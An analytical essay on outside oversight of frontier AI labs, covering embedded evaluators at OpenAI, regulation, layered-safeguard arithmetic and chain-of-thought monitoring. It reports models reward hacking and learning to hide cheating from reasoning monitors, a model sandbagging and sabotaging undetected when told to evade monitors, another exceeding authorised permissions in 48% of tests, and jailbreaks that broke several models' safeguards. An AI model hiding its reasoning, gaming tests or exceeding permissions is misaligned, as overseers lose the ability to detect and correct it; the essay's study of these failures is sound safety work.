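| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from during training, with records of its behaviour and of what the monitors found |
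| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their written reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What the internals reveal about models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems, for use with Goodfire's interpretability tools |

METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of how well OpenAI's monitors work.

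Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, which differ in how far anyone could certify the answers. One is whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls. Apollo could plant 300 examples of such reasoning and count how many a monitor caught. If it caught them all, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1%, at least for reasoning like the examples. Another question is whether models have already attempted subversion inside OpenAI. The best available answer is that nobody has found an attempt, and how strongly this suggests that there were none depends on how good the monitors turn out to be.

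### Disputes over access, money and publication

The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI has given its evaluators much less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR had suggested that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

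Talking to staff is a particular problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who believes that only two of the four organisations can really talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

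OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, but this rule will deter the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to say so if the company will hear about the conversation first. METR had asked AI companies for private interviews with staff, according to CNA.

Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records. If it could not get them, it could ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how this limited its conclusions. This arrangement lets OpenAI keep some facts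 out of the report, but it also benefits the public, because a formal statement commits the company in a way that an engineer's remark does not.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would know if the internal model turned out to be deceptive, but the public would read only about the released models.

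OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding that managers broke their own rules, since it wouldn't help anyone attack the system.

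Auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit also raise doubts about their independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, waiting periods between audit and industry jobs, and a search for audit funding that depends less on the audited company. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. That removes one reason to please the company, but evaluators who take no payment from developers need donors, and it is unclear whether donors could support regular audits of every large developer.

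Goodfire is harder to distinguish from a supplier. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a different job from certifying them.

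Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so even an evaluator with good terms could be replaced next time if the company disliked its report. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor.

### What the law adds

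A regulator can use powers that an invited evaluator lacks. The main arrangements differ in what they let outsiders examine and in what happens if the outsiders find something wrong:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can reach | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Procedures and internals: the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself | The Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
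| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Procedures, and internals where the evaluation calls for it | The developer deals with the problem under its own safety framework, and the Commission can use its powers under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Procedures: large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Procedures, on similar lines | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
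| White House accord (voluntary) | Neither by right: companies agree to independent assessments of their safety controls and negotiate the access | No legal penalty |

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate EU-wide risks. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them or whether it has enough skilled staff.

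Under the code of practice, developers should have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception makes the shortage of auditors a legal problem as well as a practical one. How much access an evaluator should receive depends on the risk. Black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while an evaluator may need access to the weights and activations of a model with dangerous new abilities.

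California's SB 53 instead makes companies' own promises enforceable, without requiring an outside audit. A developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and whether it uses third parties to do so, and it must not make materially false statements about those risks. An embedded evaluator such as METR cannot impose legal penalties, but if it found that a company had skipped a test its framework required, the Attorney General could use the evaluator's report as a starting point for a case. However, a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising little, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

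A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that evaluators could not get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court will have to decide whether he is right. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI cannot limit the state's lawyers to a list of approved employees. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin only after something has gone wrong.

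The White House accord has the weakest consequences. OpenAI has presented its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have helped evaluators gain access. But if Apollo found that OpenAI's training had rewarded models for evading their monitors, Apollo could publish the finding, with some of the evidence removed, and the board's committee could press for changes. Nothing in the accord would give a court grounds to make OpenAI stop the training.

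## Does progress on one side reduce the need for the other?

Progress inside a model reduces the need for external oversight to some extent, because an outside check is less useful when the model rarely misbehaves. But people outside the company usually don't know how often it misbehaves, and tools for inspecting the model are more useful when somebody can act on the results. How much progress on one side reduces the need for the other therefore depends on whether a measure is meant to block harm or to provide evidence.

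### Two barriers against one request

The figures in this illustration are invented. A company trains its model to refuse weapons requests and puts a separate filter outside the model to catch what gets through. The training fails on a share *p* = 0.1 of dangerous requests, and the filter would miss a share *q* = 0.2 of them. Harm can follow only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is

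*P* = *pq* = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02,

or 20 requests in every 1,000.

Suppose the company can halve the filter's miss rate, *q*, to 0.1. If *p* is 0.1, the better filter stops ten more dangerous requests in every 1,000. If better training had already cut *p* to 0.01, only two requests in 1,000 would get past both barriers, and the better filter would stop one of them. A smaller *p* lowers the value of improving *q*, so the two barriers are partial substitutes. The better filter still halves the remaining risk, so it is useful unless *p* is zero.

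The filter's value also depends on how much harm one failure does. If *p* falls to a tenth of what it was but the model can now do ten times as much damage, the better filter is worth just as much as before.

OpenAI faced a similar situation when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is also the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer, but it still extended monitoring to every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

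### When both barriers miss the same thing

The calculation changes if the requests that defeat the training also tend to defeat the filter. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures, the chance that both fail is

*P* = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With the same *p* and *q*, the square root is 0.12. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, four times the risk in the independent case. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, 100 still get past the training, but the filter now misses 80 of those instead of 20. Anyone who tested the barriers separately would get the same results as before and could easily multiply them, which would underestimate the risk. At a correlation of two thirds, the filter adds no protection because it misses every request that gets past the training.

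A determined attacker can also defeat the barriers one at a time. In 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI reported an attack designed to do this to layered filters. It succeeded in 71% of tests involving catastrophic risks, where conventional attacks had never succeeded.

Checks on AI agents inside a company can fail together without any attacker. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to AI companies. When an agent submits code, it explains what it did and why, and the human reviewer tends to accept its account of its intentions. Over several months, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the code and tests that agents have written. If the agents consistently miss a kind of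 problem, the tests they write will miss it too.

Another problem is that the monitor applies rules written for the old model to a new one until someone updates them. The researchers used public documents about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they could identify these weaknesses but not measure how often they cause failures. Their findings still suggest that a company should prefer a check that relies on different information, such as a log of the files an agent opened, which would not depend on the agent's explanation.

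### Why outsiders need to know how strong the safeguard is

So far the illustration has treated *p* as known. A regulator usually doesn't know it, and a wrong guess is expensive.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *p* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. The regulator can require a stricter filter that cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.02. The filter sometimes blocks honest customers, and this costs £10 for every dangerous request it has to deal with. Each dangerous request that gets past both barriers does £1,000 of harm. If the failures are independent, the stricter filter prevents harm worth

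0.18 × *p* × £1,000 = £180*p*

per dangerous request. That is £1.80 if the model's own safeguard is strong and £34.20 if it is weak.

A regulator who can't tell whether a model is the weak one should require the stricter filter, because its average benefit of £18 exceeds its £10 cost, for an average gain of £8. If an internal test could reliably reveal *p*, the regulator would require the filter only for the weak model, and the average gain would rise to £12.10. The test is therefore worth £4.10 per dangerous request to this regulator, but nothing to one with no power to change the requirements. Internal work used as evidence therefore complements external oversight.

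Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, apply similar reasoning to private oversight. They want developers to design models so that auditors can trace an output to the computations that produced it. A certification body could then repeat the same internal tests on each new version, and before agreeing to cover a model, an insurer could examine how easily a safety-critical part of it fails.

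This is a position paper from a company laboratory, and the tools it depends on do not yet work on the most capable models. Sengupta and colleagues also warn of "explanation theater", meaning convincing accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny. An insurer who believed such an account would underestimate *p* and might charge too little. Outside oversight can therefore work less well with a bad internal tool than with none.

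The evidence also has to reach the people who need it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites an unnamed source as saying that companies' crucial intellectual property, as they see it, can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. A company could measure *p* accurately without the public learning the result.

### Training that spoils a monitor

Work on the model can also directly damage an outside check. The clearest example is training that punishes a model whenever a monitor reading its chain of thought finds a bad plan. Such training is tempting because, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and final answers.

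In experiments published in 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks, and it found ways to pass the automatic tests without doing the work. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model that monitored its reasoning could catch it. The researchers then reduced the reward whenever the monitor flagged such a plan. Some of the cheating stopped, but the model also learned to cheat without writing about it, and the monitor missed those cases.

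This training can increase the danger while every visible measure improves. In an invented example, a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks before the training, and the monitor catches 80 of them. After the training, the model stops cheating on 60 of those 80 tasks and hides its plans on the other 20. It now cheats on 40 tasks, and the monitor catches none of them. The rate of cheating has fallen from 10% to 4%, but the rate of undetected cheating has doubled from 2% to 4%.

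For this reason, OpenAI tries to keep the automated graders that set rewards from seeing the model's reasoning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists this among the training guidelines the company published in September 2026. A developer can still use what the monitor finds. If a model cheats because a task rewards cheating, the developer can fix or remove the task. That puts less pressure on the model to hide its plans than punishing it for what it wrote would. But the model probably still faces some pressure if the developer keeps making changes until the monitor stops raising alarms.

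OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by letting graders see the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect what a model is doing) but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but OpenAI still expects that enough of it would make the reasoning less useful.

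Training a model against a detector does not always teach it to evade the detector. FAR.AI used a lie detector while training Llama and Qwen models on people's preferences between answers. Undetected deception was less common in larger models, provided the detector's training data resembled the data used to train the models. This condition is hard to meet when a model learns from millions of varied tasks.

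### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the internal monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

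These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, which is different from what it tends to do. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That result is hard to interpret if the flags came from a monitor that reads the reasoning. If *p* is the share of tasks on which a model misbehaves, and *q* is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor misses, the share of tasks with a flag is

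*p*(1 − *q*).

Halving *p* would halve the number of flags, but so would raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.6 while *p* stayed the same. So we can't tell from the number of flags alone whether the model is behaving better or has become harder to monitor.

OpenAI has further evidence that Astra behaves better. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. Evaluators can judge this kind of test by the model's actions, so the results depend less on whether its reasoning is honest. But the results would still be misleading if the model recognised the test and behaved better as a result.

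It is unclear how much of Astra's lower monitorability comes from safety training. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought a "fragile" safeguard, and there is some evidence that ordinary progress weakens it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain changes to their architecture, could reason more without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the study concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain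 of thought.

If that is right, *q* will rise for this kind of monitor even if no grader sees the reasoning. Because *P* = *pq*, each improvement to the model's own behaviour then becomes more valuable, since the monitor misses more of what goes wrong. OpenAI also concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Reading activations is one candidate, though a developer that trained against those readings could make them unreliable in the same way.

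### Protections that some companies leave out

Technical progress at one company doesn't automatically protect people from another company's model. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but FAR.AI broke those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

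Along with the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting only of protections that other developers already use in their products. Companies with weaker safeguards would therefore not have to wait for a scientific breakthrough to meet it. When FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May, a publicly available jailbreak for the previous model still worked without changes.

Someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the least safe model that is capable enough. If two companies cut *p* to 0.01 and two others leave it at 0.5, the average is about a quarter, but a criminal who compares models will choose one where *p* is 0.5. Further improvements at the first two companies would not change that.

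A rule could help here by making every company adopt protections that work. Better technology makes such a rule more valuable, because requiring a protection that nobody knows how to build achieves little, so the two approaches are complements in this way too. However, the comparison covers only four models at one point in time and does not show why two companies had weaker protections. If the reason was cost, a legal requirement would address it directly, but companies that lacked skilled staff might comply on paper and still fail the next test.

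### Good values and oversight as insurance for each other

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, and also to give a very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, at least while nobody can reliably verify a model's values. Claude may object openly to something it considers wrong and refuse to take part, but it should not lie to the people legitimately responsible for it, sabotage their work or try to escape their control.

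The constitution presents good values and acceptance of oversight as insurance against each other's failure. If training accidentally gives Claude a harmful goal but Claude still accepts correction, people can discover the problem and retrain it. If Claude has good values but training fails to make it accept oversight, people may be unable to correct it, though they can still hope it will treat them decently. The worst case happens only if both parts of the training fail.

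Accepting oversight makes some decisions worse if a model's judgement really is better than its overseers'. Anthropic accepts this because a model with bad values could be just as confident that it was right. An outsider who can't tell the two models apart has reason to want both to accept correction.

This arrangement resembles the two barriers, but both dispositions are in the weights and come from the same training process, so one flaw in that process could damage both. This is a realistic concern because of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The two failures could therefore be highly correlated, but nobody knows how strong the correlation is.

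A model's willingness to accept oversight also has no effect unless someone oversees it. A company that never looks for a harmful goal will not retrain the model to remove it. In this respect the constitution makes outside checks more useful, because monitoring and correction work better on a model that doesn't resist them. This is a reason to have people monitor the model and to give them the power to intervene.

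### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Developers also need a way to judge whether these measures together are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case for a reactor might divide the claim that the reactor will not overheat into claims about its pumps, alarms and operators, and give evidence for each.

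OpenAI proposed something similar for AI after the Hugging Face attack. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". New abilities can emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

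The guidelines combine work on the model with controls around it. Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express, developers should clean up training tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and halt progress if a model recognises tests too often. They should also attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, store records that agents can't alter, and have a live monitor that can pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company would need a separate argument for internal use or public release.

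Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. They call for different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks and records of rewards | A task that paid the model for getting round a restriction |
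| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | Evaluations and simulated attacks | A model that recognises the tests |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | A team whose agents ran without a monitor |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Trials in which a model tries to evade them | A model that can hide its reasoning |

If the claim about detection is poorly supported, the claim about internal use is weaker too, so OpenAI's findings about Astra affect more than one part of the argument. A good safety case should state this dependence. Treating the claims as independent would repeat the mistake of multiplying *p* by *q* when the failures are correlated.

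OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company's mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. Alignment and controls on the whole system become more important when the model gains wider access in deployment. This is partial substitution, since evidence that the model behaves well lets OpenAI relax some restrictions, though it requires a safety review at each stage first.

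OpenAI writes these safety cases about its own models, and its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review the decisions. A safety case therefore counts as external oversight only if outsiders can check it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying its embedded assessors' work complements its safety cases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such a test also doesn't show whether the company's monitors cover every use or how staff respond to alarms.

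### Does technical success weaken the demand for rules?

Companies and governments could respond to progress in ways the two-barrier model leaves out. If a company announces that its models are now safe, legislators might decide they no longer need to act. This is plausible but mostly conjecture.

OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 is some evidence against the idea that better alignment reduces the need for external oversight. On 3 September the company announced that Astra was its best-aligned model. Six days later its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The requirements he proposed would depend on a model's capabilities, so a company could not escape them just by claiming better alignment.

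OpenAI is only one company, and the Hugging Face attack had put it under unusual pressure. It may also expect to meet such rules more easily than smaller rivals, although that is conjecture too. Its public support shows that a company can claim technical success and still call for regulation, but it does not show how legislators respond to the claim.

Some rules deliberately let technical success reduce oversight. The EU code exempts models that are at least as safe as one already evaluated. This saves scarce evaluators from repeating work, but it also gives developers a reason to overstate how safe their models are. Regulators need a reliable way to compare the two models, or companies will win the exemption by making confident claims about safety, even when their models aren't the safest.

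### Do rules create demand for better internal tools?

There is good evidence that rules lead companies to publish more. In May 2026, OpenAI released a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework mainly applied an approach the company already had. It is evidence that the rules create a demand for documents, but it doesn't show that either set of rules led anyone to build a better way of inspecting models.

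OpenAI counts its arrangement with Goodfire towards its commitments under the White House accord, so political pressure may have created work for an interpretability company, even without a binding law. But OpenAI also wanted Goodfire's tools for its own research and might have paid for them anyway.

The stronger claims are proposals. Sengupta and colleagues think that mandates, public benchmarks and third-party audits could align companies' financial interests with safety. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that courts defer to US government agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency with good audits would be more likely to win in court, so it would have a reason to buy systems that auditors can test.

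No one has tried either proposal, and rules could also create demand for the wrong tools. If a law required every developer to submit an "interpretability report" without specifying how accurate it had to be, the cheapest product that generated a convincing report might sell best. A better rule would require testing the tool on models with planted faults and publishing how many it found. Developers would then gain from buying a tool that works. This is conjecture, based on auditors' experience with plausible evidence that turned out to be irrelevant.

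### Who favours which approach

Few people argue that work inside the model can completely replace external oversight, even among those who prioritize that work. OpenAI ranks alignment above monitoring but uses both. Dario Amodei described interpretability in 2025 as a route to highly reliable safeguards, and a year later he promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. O'Keefe defends changing the model for some risks and restricting its use for others. To justify giving up outside checks, someone would need to show that *p* is tiny for every important danger, at every developer, and that it stays tiny after further training.

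Narayanan and Kapoor put oversight of a model's use first, at least for misuse, because the model often lacks the context to recognise when it is being misused. The Next Web's essay on governance also favours external oversight, but on the grounds that an organisation needs records and controls that don't depend on the model. Progress in alignment would not remove either reason for external oversight, though both are weaker when a criminal has a copy of the weights.

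Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's layered protections are both based on the assumption that each approach will sometimes fail. Sengupta and colleagues also want both, but mainly because they think auditors need evidence from inside a model. The case for combining the approaches is strong as long as their failures are at least partly independent. The case is much weaker for adding another monitor that is built from the same model, trained on the same examples and reads the same explanation. In the illustration with a correlation of 0.5, replacing the filter with one that had the same miss rate but failed independently would cut the risk from 8% to 2%, without any improvement in the model.
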